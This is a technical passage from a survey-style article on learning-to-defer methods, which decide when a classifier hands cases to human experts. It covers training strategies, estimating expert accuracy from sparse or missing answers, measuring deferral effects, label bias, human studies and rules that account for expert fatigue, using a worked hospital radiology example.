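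With γ at 0.5, a wrong answer in the hospital has a weight of 0.135. On unusual scans, the model's average weight is 0.80 + 0.20 × 0.135 = 0.827 and the human's is 0.931, so the ratio of model to human is 0.89. The ratio is 1.024 on ambiguous scans and 1.027 on routine ones. A threshold of 1 therefore defers only the unusual scans. If the hospital wanted people to read more scans, it could raise the threshold to 1.025, which would also defer the ambiguous ones without retraining.

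The paper proves consistency only for a fixed consultation cost and its matching threshold, so the proof doesn't cover changing the threshold. Even so, one trained rule performed well across many deferral rates in experiments on photographs and medical images. The experts were neural networks, usually larger than the model. The post-hoc methods performed about equally well on clean data, but differed when the researchers added wrong labels, made some classes rare or gave the expert a speciality. Deferring on the model's confidence alone did very badly on skin images with a specialist expert. The experiments did not include joint training, so they don't show which approach is more accurate.

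A jointly trained system can also change its deferral rate. In the chest X-ray experiment, Mozannar and Sontag ranked the cases by how far the deferral score exceeded the highest label score, then deferred as many of the top-ranked cases as they needed to. But if the deferral rate is lowered, a specialised classifier may have learned little about the extra cases it has to classify.

Data collection is often a stronger reason to train in stages. A hospital may have thousands of scans with confirmed diagnoses but only a few hundred that a particular doctor has read. Staged training can use every scan to train the classifier and keep the doctor's readings for the deferral rule, while joint training in its basic form can use only the scans the doctor has read.

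Charusaie and colleagues proved a better error bound for staged training in this situation, provided the class of classifiers contains the best possible one. In their CIFAR-10 experiment, which used the simulated expert described above, staged training was also more accurate when few images had the expert's answers. Joint training improved if the network first learned from the other images, but it was still less accurate than staged training with the fewest expert answers.

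### When no human is available

Leitão, Saleiro and colleagues (2022), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making*, object that specialisation makes the system fragile. Their example is online payments, where a model handles most purchases and fraud analysts review perhaps the hardest 5%. A jointly trained classifier may never have learned to judge that 5%, so it would decide those purchases badly if the analysts were away.

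The same weakness makes the classifier less useful to the people who review the cases it defers. Fraud analysts often see the model's score when they review a purchase, and a specialised classifier's scores would be least accurate on the purchases it defers to them. Leitão and colleagues therefore recommend training the classifier first and the deferral rule second. Alves and colleagues agree, noting that experts work different schedules and take days off. They train the parts separately in their own system for fraud alerts.

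How far the objection applies depends on the loss. It applies to the method in *Predict Responsibly*, where deferred cases contribute little to the classifier's training, and to L_CE with α = 0. With α = 1, the classifier still learns from every case, but this setting did no better than the confidence baseline in the 200 simulations. A small model gains accuracy when its training gives little weight to the human's cases, but this also makes it fragile.

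With a doctor present, the hospital's specialised model gives the system 12 more correct answers per 1,000 scans than the general model does. With no doctor, it gives 18 fewer, and it is right on only half of unusual scans, which is no better than chance. If absences are unrelated to the kind of scan, the specialised model gives more correct answers overall as long as a doctor is available for more than 60% of scans. A hospital might still reject it because it does so poorly on unusual scans when no doctor is available.

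Mixing ordinary cross-entropy into L_RS, as Mozannar and colleagues suggested, softens the trade-off by keeping the classifier usable on every case, though it specialises less. The hospital could also keep both models and switch to the general one whenever no doctor is on duty. It would then get 930 scans right on staffed days and 906 on the others, but would have two models to test and maintain. The general model could also supply the score that a doctor sees.

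Joint training therefore suits a team that trains its own small model, has the expert's answers for most of its training cases, and can expect the expert's strengths to be uneven and stable. Post-hoc deferral is safer with a large or purchased model, few expert answers or changing staff. A team that is unsure can start with a post-hoc rule and retrain a copy of the classifier on only the cases that the rule keeps. If the copy is no more accurate than the original on new cases that the rule keeps, specialisation is of little benefit. A 2021 method by Okati, De and Gomez-Rodriguez similarly retrains the classifier repeatedly on the cases where it outperforms the human, then fits the deferral rule at the end. According to Charusaie and colleagues, this method has performed about as well as L_CE in experiments.

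## How does the system learn how accurate its humans are?

The system learns from a record of past cases, each with the input x, the correct label y and the expert's answer m. The expert has to answer without seeing the model's output, because an expert who has seen the model's label may repeat it, and the record would then reflect the model's accuracy instead of the expert's. When there are several experts, the standard methods need an answer from every expert on every case.

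Few workplaces have a record of every person's answer to every case, because they employ several people in order to divide the cases among them. Most cases carry the answer of one person or, as Alves and colleagues note, of a small part of the team. Where people see the model's score first, as fraud analysts often do, the score also influences their answers. To build a complete record, a hospital would have to pay its doctors to read old scans again, and then pay each new doctor to read them too.

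### How many answers are enough?

Suppose the hospital's radiologist has read 50 unusual scans with confirmed diagnoses and got 46 right. Her estimated accuracy is 92%, and the usual 95% margin is 1.96 × √(0.92 × 0.08 / 50), or about 7.5 percentage points either way. The model is right on 80% of these scans. The 12-point gap is somewhat larger than the margin, so the hospital has good reason to defer such scans to her. An exact calculation, which is more reliable for percentages close to 100, puts her accuracy between about 81% and 98%.

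Only one scan in ten is unusual, so the hospital would need about 500 random scans to get 50 unusual ones. With 100 random scans, it would have about 10 unusual ones and a margin of roughly 17 points, which is wider than the gap. If the hospital sorted its 50 unusual scans into five finer kinds to look for a better routing rule, it would again have only about 10 scans of each kind and a similarly wide margin.

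On ambiguous scans, the model is only 2 points more accurate than the doctor. Reducing the margin of error to 2 points would take about 2,100 readings of ambiguous scans, or more than 10,000 scans of all kinds. But a mistake matters less here, because sending all 200 ambiguous scans in every 1,000 to the doctor instead of the model would mean four fewer correct answers and take up the doctor's time.

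The hospital can reduce the number of readings it needs by choosing which scans the doctor reads. In the example, the model reports 80% confidence on unusual scans and on no others, so the hospital could pick out 50 scans with that score instead of having her read 500. Charusaie and colleagues designed a similar method that chooses the expert's cases step by step. The approach depends on knowing roughly which kinds of scan to check. If the doctor were also better than the model on a few kinds of routine scan, the hospital would not learn this from a sample made up only of unusual scans.

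### Filling in the missing answers

A hospital may have a confirmed diagnosis for every scan but the doctor's reading for only a few. It can then train a model to guess her other readings, as Mozannar and Sontag did with crowdworkers' answers to photographs. Hemmer, Thede and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Defer with Limited Expert Predictions*, turned this idea into a general procedure:

1. Train a network on all the scans and their correct labels, so that it represents similar scans by similar numbers.
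2. Use those numbers to train a small model that predicts whether the doctor would read a scan correctly. It learns from her few readings and from its own confident predictions on the remaining scans.
3. Fill in the gaps. Where the small model predicts that she would be right, enter the correct label. Elsewhere, enter a wrong label at random.

Any learning-to-defer method can then train on the completed record. Hemmer and colleagues tested three of them on chest X-rays with one real radiologist's readings. With only 12 of those readings, the systems beat both the radiologist and the model, and on average they reached about 99% of the accuracy they had with the complete set. In a test with simulated experts on CIFAR-100, grouped into 20 classes, L_CE also reached about 99% of its complete-set accuracy with 120 expert answers.

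That percentage makes the result look better than it is. In the running example, the best routing gets 918 scans right, 12 more than the model alone. 99% of 918 is 909, so a system at that level would get only three more right than the model alone. Twelve readings by a radiologist can show that she is usually right, but they are too few to show much about which X-rays she gets wrong.

Imputation adds no evidence about the doctor. If the hospital used her 50 readings of unusual scans to impute 950 more, a calculation that counted all 1,000 as real would give a margin of error of 1.7 percentage points, but the true margin would still be about 7.5. The procedure also assumes that she does about equally well on scans that look alike. That assumption fails when her accuracy depends on information outside the scan, such as the patient's history.

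Nguyen, Do and Carneiro (2025), in *Probabilistic Learning to Defer*, treat the missing answers as hidden variables. Their method gives each expert a separate network. It estimates probabilities for each missing answer from the current networks and the correct label, retrains the networks on the record completed with those probabilities, and repeats. Because it revises the probabilities each round, an early wrong guess does not stay in the data, whereas it can with Hemmer and colleagues' procedure.

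To test this, Nguyen and colleagues deleted 30%, 50% or 70% of the experts' answers at random and measured system accuracy averaged over all levels of coverage. On CIFAR-100, they simulated two experts, each perfect on half of the 20 classes and wrong half the time on the others. Their method's average accuracy fell from 75.4% with every answer present to 71.2% with 70% missing. At that same level of missing answers, a simple method that trained only on the available answers scored 67.7%, and two versions of imputation scored 66.5% and 65.5%. The simulated experts made their mistakes at random within a class, so similar images did not receive similar answers and there was no pattern for the imputation model to learn.

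Results with real annotators were less clear. On images of colon tissue read by two pathologists, average accuracy was 89.5% with all the answers, 90.5% with 30% missing and 88.4% with 70% missing. On microscope images of mouse bone, with eight annotators, it rose from 79.6% with complete answers to 83.1% with 70% missing. Losing data should not improve accuracy, and Nguyen and colleagues attribute the rise mainly to annotators whose accuracy differed between the training and test images. A system given complete answers came to rely on an annotator who then did worse on the test images. These two tests suggest that the method can handle missing answers, but they can't show how much missing answers reduce its accuracy.

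Alves and colleagues need only one analyst's answer per case. They train a single model for the whole team, which uses the case and the analyst's identity to predict whether that analyst would be right. Patterns learned from colleagues help the model make predictions for an analyst with a short record. If analysts saw the classifier's score when they decided, the model can take that score as another input, so the hospital or bank can still use answers that the classifier influenced. The estimates then describe analysts who see the score, not analysts working unaided.

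All of these methods can go wrong depending on why answers are missing. Answers missing at random leave a fair sample of each person's work, but workplaces rarely assign cases at random. If a department uses referral letters to send its hardest scans to a senior doctor, the junior doctor's record will contain mostly easy scans. A model given only the images will overestimate how well the junior doctor would do on the hard scans, and may rank the senior doctor below her.

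### A doctor the system has never seen

A deferral rule trained on one doctor's decisions can do worse than the model alone when a new doctor takes over. *Learning to Defer to a Population* (Tailor, Patra and colleagues, 2024) addresses this by making the rule depend on both the case and the expert. Before a new doctor starts, she answers a small set of cases with known labels, and the system adjusts the rule to her answers.

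One study proposes two ways to learn how accurate a new doctor is. The first starts with a model of a typical expert and fine-tunes it on the doctor's answers. The second feeds her answers into a network that condenses them into a description of her abilities. One version of this network uses attention to give more weight to her answers on past cases that resemble the current one. In both methods, the system trains on many experts, so it learns how experts tend to differ.

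A system learns much more from a new doctor's first few answers if it already knows how accuracy varies among doctors. Suppose half of the available doctors are right on 92% of unusual scans and the other half on 75%. The average is 83.5%, which is 3.5 points above the model's 80%, so a rule built for the average doctor would send unusual scans to every doctor. Now suppose a new doctor reads ten unusual scans first. If she gets all ten right, the probability that she belongs to the better group rises from 50% to 89%, and the system should defer to her. If she gets seven right, it falls to 12%, and the model should keep the scans.

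The method assumes that new doctors come from the same population as those in the training data. Tailor and colleagues argue that radiologists share much of their training and certification, which makes the assumption plausible for a new colleague or a stand-in from a neighbouring hospital. It is less plausible for someone trained in another country or under a different protocol. The system also needs a large record from many doctors before it can adapt to a new one, so much of the data collection happens earlier. *Learning To Defer To A Population With Limited Demonstrations* (2025) addresses the shortage of expert answers in this setting, and *Expert-Agnostic Learning to Defer* (2025) presents a method that needs no expert answers on the training images.

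### What happens once the rule is running?

Once a deferral rule is in use, the hospital collects human answers only on the scans that the rule defers. Under the best rule in the example, each batch of 1,000 scans adds 100 readings, all of unusual scans. The hospital therefore keeps learning about the doctor's accuracy on unusual scans, where it already relies on her, but learns nothing about her accuracy on other scans.

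As a result, underestimates of a doctor's accuracy last longer than overestimates, and some are permanent. Suppose the hospital starts with ten readings of unusual scans by the doctor who is right on 92% of them. There is about a 4% chance that she gets seven or fewer right, in which case she looks worse than the model. The rule then keeps all the unusual scans, so she never reads another and the estimate is never corrected. If instead a doctor who is right on only 75% has a lucky start, the rule defers to her, and the hospital can discover the overestimate as her mistakes accumulate.

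The usual remedy is to deviate from the rule at random now and then. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (Dang, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that does this for a stream of cases in which the available experts change over time. After each case, the system learns only whether the option it chose was right. With probability γ it picks at random among all the labels and available experts, and otherwise it takes the option with the highest score. In the main version, γ for case number t is t^(−1/3), capped at one half, so it falls to 10% at the thousandth case and 1% at the millionth.

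Random choices send humans few of the cases that the rule would normally keep, so each human answer on those cases must represent many others. With two labels and one doctor, the system has three options: choose either label or defer to the doctor. At the thousandth scan, the doctor has a 3.3% chance of receiving a scan that the rule would not send her, so the method weights her answer by 1/0.033, or about 30. This keeps the training objective correct on average, but a few heavily weighted answers make it noisy.

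Dang and colleagues compared the method's total cost with that of the best fixed linear rule chosen in hindsight. They proved that the expected excess grows no faster than T^(2/3), where T is the number of cases, so the bound on the average excess per case falls tenfold when the stream is a thousand times longer. The proof assumes that a single linear rule does as well on the surrogate loss as choosing the best linear rule for each case separately. The bound still holds if the experts' accuracy drifts, provided that the input includes whatever causes the drift.

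Tests of a variant of the method used 100,000 Reuters news stories in four categories and three simulated experts. Each expert was always right on two categories and guessed on the others. During the hardest test, the experts' specialities and working times changed. Even then, the system sent most stories to experts who classified them correctly.

A hospital could not use this form of exploration as it stands, because a random choice among all the options sometimes selects the less likely label. At the rate reached by the thousandth scan, an extra 3.3% of scans would receive that label, regardless of the model's confidence. The hospital could instead have the doctor read a random 5% of the scans that the model keeps, or about 45 of every 1,000 scans overall, and compare her readings with the model's. No patient would receive a random diagnosis, but her workload would rise from 100 scans to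 145 per 1,000.

### Measuring what deferral changed

Selective feedback also makes it harder to judge whether deferral is working. *A Causal Framework for Evaluating Deferring Systems* (Palomba, Pugnana and colleagues, 2024) analyzes deferral like a medical treatment and examines how accurate the system would have been on the same cases without it.

If the hospital can still run its model on the deferred scans and later confirms the diagnoses, it can calculate the effect of deferral by subtracting the model's accuracy on those scans from the human's. In the example, this is 92 − 80 = 12 points. Multiplying by the share of scans deferred, 10%, gives the gain in system accuracy, 1.2 points. On chest X-rays with radiologists' recorded readings, Palomba and colleagues found an effect of 20.9 points at 80% coverage. On photographs of galaxies, the effect was negative at coverages below 70% and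 not clearly different from zero at 80% or 90%.

Once a hospital starts routing scans, it can't observe how doctors would have done on the ones the model keeps. Palomba and colleagues use a regression discontinuity design, which compares cases just on either side of a threshold. Suppose doctors are right on 88% of the scans with deferral scores just above the threshold, which go to them, and the model is right on 84% of those just below it. If the two groups of scans are otherwise alike, a doctor adds about 4 percentage points of accuracy at the threshold, and the hospital would gain accuracy by deferring slightly more scans.

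This estimate applies only near the threshold. It assumes that neither party's expected accuracy jumps there and that a doctor's result on one scan does not depend on which other scans she receives. Fatigue could make the second assumption false. The estimate also requires many scans with similar scores. In Palomba and colleagues' tests on real datasets, most of the estimates were not statistically significant, perhaps because the test sets were small.

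### Who decides which answer is correct?

Every method so far measures accuracy against a correct label, and in many datasets that label comes from the same kind of expert as the one being measured. For the chest X-rays that Hemmer and colleagues used, a panel of three radiologists read each image. If they disagreed, they reviewed it again with one another's notes, for up to five rounds, and their conclusion became the label. The researchers measured the accuracy of a radiologist who had sat on those panels. For the colon tissue images, a majority vote of three pathologists set the label, and Nguyen and colleagues scored the same pathologists against it.

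Scoring people against a majority vote that includes their own favours them over the model. Suppose three doctors are each right on 80% of scans with two possible labels, make independent errors and set the label by majority. A doctor disagrees with the majority only when both of the others contradict her, which happens on 0.8 × 0.2² + 0.2 × 0.8² = 16% of scans, so her measured accuracy is 84%. The majority is right on 89.6% of scans. A model that is also 80% accurate, with independent errors, agrees with the majority on 0.8 × 0.896 + 0.2 × 0.104 = 73.8% of scans. The doctor therefore appears about 10 points more accurate than the model when the two are equally good, and a rule trained on these scores would defer scans to her for no benefit.

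Shared mistakes distort the comparison further. If all three doctors miss the same faint shadow, they all count as right, and a model that detected it counts as wrong. A later test such as a biopsy gives a better label. Without one, the hospital can at least score each doctor against a label based only on her colleagues' readings. Neither method helps much in content moderation, where the correct label may just be what most moderators would say.

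Published accuracy figures for the same person can be hard to reconcile. Nguyen and colleagues report 99% accuracy for a radiologist who also appears in Hemmer and colleagues' experiment. In that experiment, systems given 12 of the radiologist's readings were more accurate than the radiologist and about 1% less accurate than systems given the full record. If the radiologist was right on 99% of those test X-rays, the systems with the full record must have made almost no mistakes. It seems more likely that the two papers measured the radiologist's accuracy differently.

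Statistical methods can estimate the true labels and each annotator's accuracy together. *Robust Assignment of Labels for Active Learning with Sparse and Noisy Annotations* (2023) describes a standard method that estimates the shares of positive and negative cases that each annotator labels correctly. It assumes that annotators err independently once the true label is fixed, and that their answers depend only on that label, not on the particular case. The second assumption is a poor fit for learning to defer, because a deferral rule relies on differences in a person's accuracy from case to case. It implies that a doctor who recognises disease on 90% of diseased scans does so equally often on routine and unusual ones.

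### Simulated experts

Simulating the expert avoids the problem of missing answers, because a program can answer every case. The most common method, which Mozannar and Sontag used on CIFAR-10, is to simulate an expert that is perfect on some classes and guesses on the rest. Hemmer and colleagues used a finer version on CIFAR-100. They drew the expert's strengths from 100 narrow categories, favouring similar ones, while the classifier had to label only the 20 broader groups.

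Alves and colleagues relay the criticism that such experts are too simple, because their accuracy depends on a single feature of the case or on none. Human errors are likely to depend on how difficult the individual case is. This simplicity also makes the experts' accuracy unusually easy to learn. On CIFAR-10, someone guessing among ten labels has a one in 1,000 chance of getting three images right, so three answers per class, or 30 in all, would almost certainly show which classes the expert knows. In the hospital, 50 answers on a single kind of scan were barely enough to show that the doctor was more accurate than the model.

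For their own tests, Alves and colleagues built nine simulated fraud analysts whose chance of error varies with the details of each transaction. These error patterns are harder to learn and probably closer to how people behave, but the researchers still chose the formula that produces them, and real analysts may err in ways it leaves out.

Alves and colleagues wrote in 2024 that most authors simulate their experts because large public datasets with several people's answers are scarce. In later work, Nguyen and colleagues used one dataset with simulated experts and three with recorded human answers, while Dang and colleagues' main test used only simulated experts. The recorded answers come from people who labelled a dataset for other purposes. None of them received a case because a model had declined it.

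## Does human accuracy hold once the machine picks the cases?

The routing totals in earlier sections assume that people are as accurate on deferred cases as they were on similar cases in the past. In the hospital, the human got 92% of unusual scans right when she read scans of every kind. Once the deferral rule is running, she reads only unusual scans, and she may know that a machine chose them. If her accuracy on them falls to 78%, the system gets 686 + 140 + 78 = 904 scans right, two fewer than the model alone. The model gets 80% of the unusual scans right, so deferral lowers the total whenever her accuracy on them is below 80%.

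A change in her accuracy would also undermine the argument for the deferral rule. The best rule decides each case separately, which works only if a(x), her chance of being right on scan x, stays the same whatever else the rule sends her. Otherwise a(x) also depends on the rule r, so every adjustment to the rule changes her accuracy on scans she was already reading, and we cannot estimate the change from older records. Joint training has the same weakness, because the surrogate losses use her recorded answer as if it were the one she would give after a deferral.

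### A test on wildlife photographs

*Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (Bondi, Koster and colleagues, 2021) tested the assumption that human accuracy holds once the machine picks the cases, using photographs from camera traps in the Serengeti. Movement triggers these cameras, but so do heat and wind, and about seven in ten pictures contain no animal. The task was to decide whether an animal was present. Volunteers had already labelled the pictures for a public research project, and their consensus served as the correct label.

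The model gave each photograph a score between 0 and 1 for the presence of an animal. The deferral rule sent a photograph to a human if the score fell between two cut-offs. To set the cut-offs, the researchers searched a grid of values for the pair that gave the highest system accuracy, using the volunteers' recorded labels as the human answers. On those labels, an individual volunteer was right on 96.1% of photographs and the model on 97.2%. At least one of the two was right on 99.4%. The chosen rule deferred about 1% of photographs and, on the recorded labels, was more accurate than either the volunteer or the model alone.

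They then showed deferred photographs to 198 people recruited online. Each participant judged 80 photographs, 20 in each of four conditions: no message, a note that the model had deferred, the model's prediction, or both the note and the prediction. The researchers assigned photographs to conditions at random and did not tell participants that the model had deferred on all 80.

| | Prediction hidden | Prediction shown |
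|---|---|---|
| No mention of deferral | 58.4% | about 56.5% |
| Told that the model deferred | 61.9% | about 59% |

The left column gives the paper's figures, and the right column follows from the averages it reports. Guessing would have scored 50%.

The 96.1% human accuracy covers photographs of every difficulty, while the 58% comes from an experiment that used only the hardest 1%, so the gap doesn't show that deferral made people less accurate. The researchers also picked the 80 photographs so that the model was right on half of them, with equal numbers of each type of right and wrong answer. This made the comparison between messages fair, but neither the model's 50% nor the participants' scores estimate accuracy in the field.

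The paper's appendix allows a rough correction. Of about 150,000 test photographs, the rule deferred 1,297, and the model was right on 57.7% of those. Without seeing the model's prediction, participants were right on 66.3% of the photographs it had classified correctly and 50.5% of the others. If those rates held for all 1,297, people would be right on about 60% (0.577 × 66.3 + 0.423 × 50.5), only about 2 percentage points better than the model. People were less accurate on the photographs the model got wrong, which limited how many of its mistakes they could correct.

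For the system as a whole, human answers that were 96.1% accurate on the deferred photographs would raise accuracy by about a third of a percentage point. At 60%, the gain is about 0.02 points, which would hardly justify asking anyone. (The volunteers' own accuracy on these particular photographs was probably below 96.1% too, so the first figure is optimistic.)

Some of the participants' apparent errors may come from wrong labels. The volunteers had labelled some photographs in groups of three taken in quick succession, and gave all three the same label even if the animal had walked out of view by the last one. In a random sample of 400 training photographs, the researchers found three with an animal label but no visible animal. That is under 1%, but the rule deferred only about 1% of photographs, and mislabelled ones could easily be overrepresented among those the model seemed to get wrong.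 A participant who correctly saw no animal in a mislabelled photograph would also be counted as wrong.

### What should the person be told?

The comparison between messages avoids these problems because the same people judged photographs from the same set under all four conditions. Telling them that the model had deferred raised accuracy by 3.5 points. Bondi and colleagues suggest that participants took this message to mean the photograph was difficult and concentrated harder, but they did not record response times, which might have supported that explanation.

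Showing the prediction lowered accuracy overall. On photographs that the model had classified correctly, seeing its prediction without the deferral note raised participants' accuracy by 5.1 points. On those it had got wrong, the prediction lowered their accuracy by 8.7 points, to 41.9%, which is worse than guessing. The loss was probably larger than the gain because people already agreed with most of the model's correct answers. Without any message, participants agreed with the model 69.6% of the time on photographs it got right and 44.9% of the time on those it got wrong, so its mistakes could sway more people. Participants were also more than twice as likely to move towards the prediction when they were unsure.

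These two effects determine when a prediction is worth showing. If the model is right on a share s of the deferred cases, showing its prediction changes accuracy by

5.1s − 8.7(1 − s) points,

which is positive only if s is above 63%. At 57.7%, the model's accuracy on all the deferred photographs, the prediction would cost about 0.7 points. A hospital that deferred only unusual scans would be well above the threshold, because its model is right on 80% of them. But the sizes of the two effects come from one group of people looking at one kind of picture, and radiologists may be harder to sway.

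Bondi and colleagues expect the details to vary between datasets and levels of expertise. Two specialists who worked with the Serengeti data took the same test, and the deferral note helped both, although their results differed in other ways. The design may have exaggerated the note's benefit, because participants saw it on only half of their photographs and could give those extra attention. A moderator who receives only deferred posts would see the note on every one and have no easier posts to relax on.

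### When the mix of cases changes

Deferral can also change how often people see what they are looking for. About 30% of camera-trap pictures contain an animal, compared with 46% of those the rule deferred (603 of 1,297). In other settings, targets may become rarer, such as abusive posts in a moderation queue after a filter has removed the obvious abuse. Psychologists who study visual search have found that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which they call the prevalence effect.

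A standard model of detection shows why the mix matters even if a reader's eyesight does not change. Suppose each scan gives her an impression of how suspicious it looks, and she reports disease if the impression exceeds a threshold. For healthy scans, the impressions follow a bell curve centred on 0, and for diseased scans they follow one centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. If a share p of the scans shows disease, the threshold that produces the fewest errors is

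1 + ½ ln((1 − p) / p).

The threshold rises as disease becomes rarer, because a doubtful scan is then more likely to be healthy.

| Scans she reads | Threshold | Diseased scans found | Healthy scans cleared | All scans right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% diseased | 2.10 | 46% | 98% | 93% |
| 50% diseased, old threshold | 2.10 | 46% | 98% | 72% |
| 50% diseased, best threshold | 1.00 | 84% | 84% | 84% |

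The reader's recorded accuracy is 93%, but on a deferred queue in which half the scans show disease, she gets 72% right until she adjusts and 84% afterwards. Even if the model were right on 88% of that queue, a rule based on her record would still send it to her. In the opposite case, a reader used to a queue that is half diseased finds 84% of the disease, but if the rule then sends her a queue with 10% disease and she adopts the best threshold for it, she finds only 46%. Her overall accuracy rises while she misses a larger share of the disease, so a hospital that cares most about missed disease should track that rate separately.

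The wildlife experiment cannot measure these effects because it kept the share of photographs with animals at half throughout. A hospital could reduce the problem by telling readers what share of deferred scans has turned out to show disease. It could also mix in some scans that the model would normally keep, though this would give readers more scans to read.

### Delegation compared with advice

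Earlier deferral studies, including the one by Wilder and colleagues, mostly used answers from people who did not know they were on a team with a machine. *Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming* (2025), a review of experiments on people working with AI agents, describes a test by Hemmer and colleagues in which an AI system delegated tasks to people. Delegation improved their performance and satisfaction, whether or not they knew the system was choosing their tasks.

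That finding is encouraging, but people may do better on delegated tasks for two reasons. The system may have picked tasks that suit them, which is the purpose of routing, or they may have become better at the same tasks. Only the second would mean that past records underestimate people's accuracy. The deferral note in the wildlife experiment had this second effect, since it raised accuracy on photographs from the same set. The review also describes "conditional delegation", in which people and the system agree in advance on the kinds of cases the system can handle, so people would have some idea of why a case had reached them.

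In 2023, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues studied the alternative, a decision aid, with professional radiologists, who combined their own information with an AI system's predictions. According to *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), the predictions did not improve the radiologists' performance on average. The 2026 paper also cites evidence of automation neglect, in which people give a model's advice too little weight. In the wildlife experiment, uncertain participants gave the model's advice too much weight when it was wrong.

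If advice made no difference to the human in the running example, she would read all 1,000 scans and get 893 right. Routing would match that total even if her accuracy on the 100 unusual scans fell to 67% (686 + 140 + 67 = 893), and she would read only those 100. Routing can therefore beat unhelpful advice at a lower human accuracy than it needs to beat full automation, which requires her to stay above 80%.

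People's response to a machine can also shift over months of use. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists while a hospital system introduced a tool that flags blood clots in the lungs. The radiologists rejected 30% of the tool's positive findings at first and 12% by the second year. Some radiologists rejected half of the positive findings, while others rejected almost none.

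The tool gave advice and did not route scans, and a falling rejection rate could reflect justified trust or less careful checking. But doctors who receive deferred scans for two years will form a view of what a deferral means. They might, for example, come to treat it as a sign of disease and report disease on weaker evidence, and an initial trial would not detect a habit that develops later.

A hospital can watch for such changes using the method Palomba and colleagues proposed, which compares the doctor and the model on deferred scans whose diagnoses are later confirmed. If she gets 78 of the first 100 right, the 95% margin of error is about 8 points either way. This shows that her accuracy has fallen below the 92% in her record, but not whether it is now below the model's 80%.

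### Accuracy that changes during the day

A person's accuracy can also vary within a single shift. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a 2020 study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms. Their specificity, the share of healthy cases they correctly cleared, fell from 82.7% in the early morning to 71.7% in the late morning. Some of the fall could be due to radiologists reporting cancer more readily, which would also find more cancers.

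Mou and colleagues looked for similar declines among the 2,571 crowdworkers who labelled photographs for CIFAR-10H. Each had labelled 200 photographs in one session, with ten attention checks mixed in. Accuracy fell by more than 10 points between the first and second halves for 18 workers, fewer than 1% of the total, and nine of those 18 had passed the checks. Large declines were therefore rare on this short, easy task, but they may be more common in work that lasts a whole day.

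If the human's accuracy changes with time t, the best rule defers when

aₜ(x) ≥ max pₖ(x),

where aₜ(x) is her chance of being right on case x at time t. Suppose the radiologist gets 92% of unusual scans right in the morning and 76% in the afternoon, with 50 arriving in each half of the day. A rule based on her average of 84% sends her all 100, and she gets 46 + 38 = 84 right. A rule that knows the time sends her only the morning's scans and leaves the model to get 40 of the afternoon's 50 right, for a total of 86. If she fell only to 82% in the afternoon, she would still be ahead of the model all day, and knowing the time would bring no benefit. Fatigue affects routing only when it changes which party is more accurate.

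### Rules that track the expert

Mou and colleagues built two versions of a time-aware rule and trained both with a form of the loss L_CE. The first learns a separate deferral output for each position in a session, such as the tenth or the fiftieth case. The second uses a recurrent network, which carries information forward from one case to the next. It takes as input the current case and whether the expert's last checked answer was right. While the model handles cases, the expert gives no new answers, so the network keeps using the most recent result.

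No available record has an expert's answer to every training image at a known point in a session, so the researchers simulated experts whose chance of being right depended only on how far they were through a sequence of 50 images. They based each simulated expert's accuracy on that of one of three CIFAR-10H workers, chosen because their accuracy had changed a lot. The researchers also replayed the workers' 200 real answers in their original order.

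| Worker's pattern | Standard rule, simulated answers | History-based rule, simulated answers | Standard rule, real answers | History-based rule, real answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate, then a sharp decline | 90.4% | 93.7% | 87.7% | 91.5% |
| Brief lapse, then recovery | 91.5% | 93.7% | 89.0% | 90.8% |
| Late decline, partial recovery | 93.9% | 94.8% | 95.3% | 96.1% |

The history-based rule had higher system accuracy in every comparison, although the gain on the third worker's real answers was within the margin of error. The simpler rule, with one deferral output per position, did about equally well.

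But the real answers are a weaker test than they appear to be, because the researchers calculated each worker's accuracy curve from the same 200 answers that they later replayed. The test shows that the rule still works when errors depend partly on the image, as real errors do, but not that a worker would follow the same curve in another session. The second worker's lapse came between about the 100th and the 120th photograph, and there is little reason to expect it at the same point the next day.

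Most of the gain came from learning the curve. When the researchers withheld all feedback on whether the expert's answers were right, system accuracy in the simulations fell by at most 0.36 points. Feedback helped more when an expert departed from the expected pattern, but it only partly offset the loss. For the second worker, the rule beat the standard one by 2.15 points in the usual pattern. When that worker's accuracy unexpectedly dipped by 15 points for five images, the lead shrank to 0.74 points, of which feedback contributed 0.39.

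A further test used chest X-rays and a simulated radiologist who tired over a working week. The fatigue pattern came from a 2021 study of 117,402 reports by radiologists in training. As the day went on, their first drafts differed more from the versions reviewed by senior staff, and the recovery after midday became weaker towards the end of the week. Mou and colleagues scaled this pattern to the range of accuracies measured for three radiologists and found that the changes were too small to alter the routing. They therefore ran what they call a stress test, exaggerating the changes until the simulated radiologist's accuracy ranged from 50% to 100%. The system's average AUROC was then 0.792 with the standard rule and 0.836 with the history-based one. For a hospital, the more useful result may be that drift of a plausible size would not have changed which cases went to the radiologist.

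On hate speech, the simulated experts' accuracy changed even faster. One fell from 100% to 55% over ten tweets. The history-based rule scored 0.9 to 1.4 points higher than the standard rule with the three experts tested.

Tracking an expert also has the limitation described earlier. Once the system stops deferring to a tired doctor, it cannot detect when she has recovered. Mou and colleagues suggest the same remedy of deferring an extra case now and then. They also warn that employers could use a running record of mistakes to monitor staff, and recommend using it only for deferral decisions.

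### Rules that plan for fatigue

In the tracking method, the expert's accuracy changes over time regardless of how the system routes cases. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) instead assumes that the deferred cases themselves cause the fatigue. Each deferral then makes the human's later answers less reliable, so the system has to consider future cases when it routes the current one.

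Suppose the radiologist gets 92% of unusual scans right for the first 60 readings of a session and 76% after that, while the model gets 80% right. Sending her all 100 unusual scans gives 55.2 + 30.4 = 85.6 correct answers on average. Sending her 60 and leaving 40 to the model gives 55.2 + 32 = 87.2. Each of her first 60 readings adds an average of 0.12 correct answers when used on an unusual scan instead of leaving it to the model. If the system instead used one of those readings on a kind of scan where she leads by only 0.05, overall accuracy would fall, even though she is more accurate than the model on that scan.

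Zhang and colleagues use a smooth curve in place of this sudden drop. If the human has answered n deferred cases, her accuracy is

w₀ + (w_peak − w₀)(n / n₁)² for n up to n₁, and

w_base + (w_peak − w_base) / (1 + e^(k(n − n₂))) after that.

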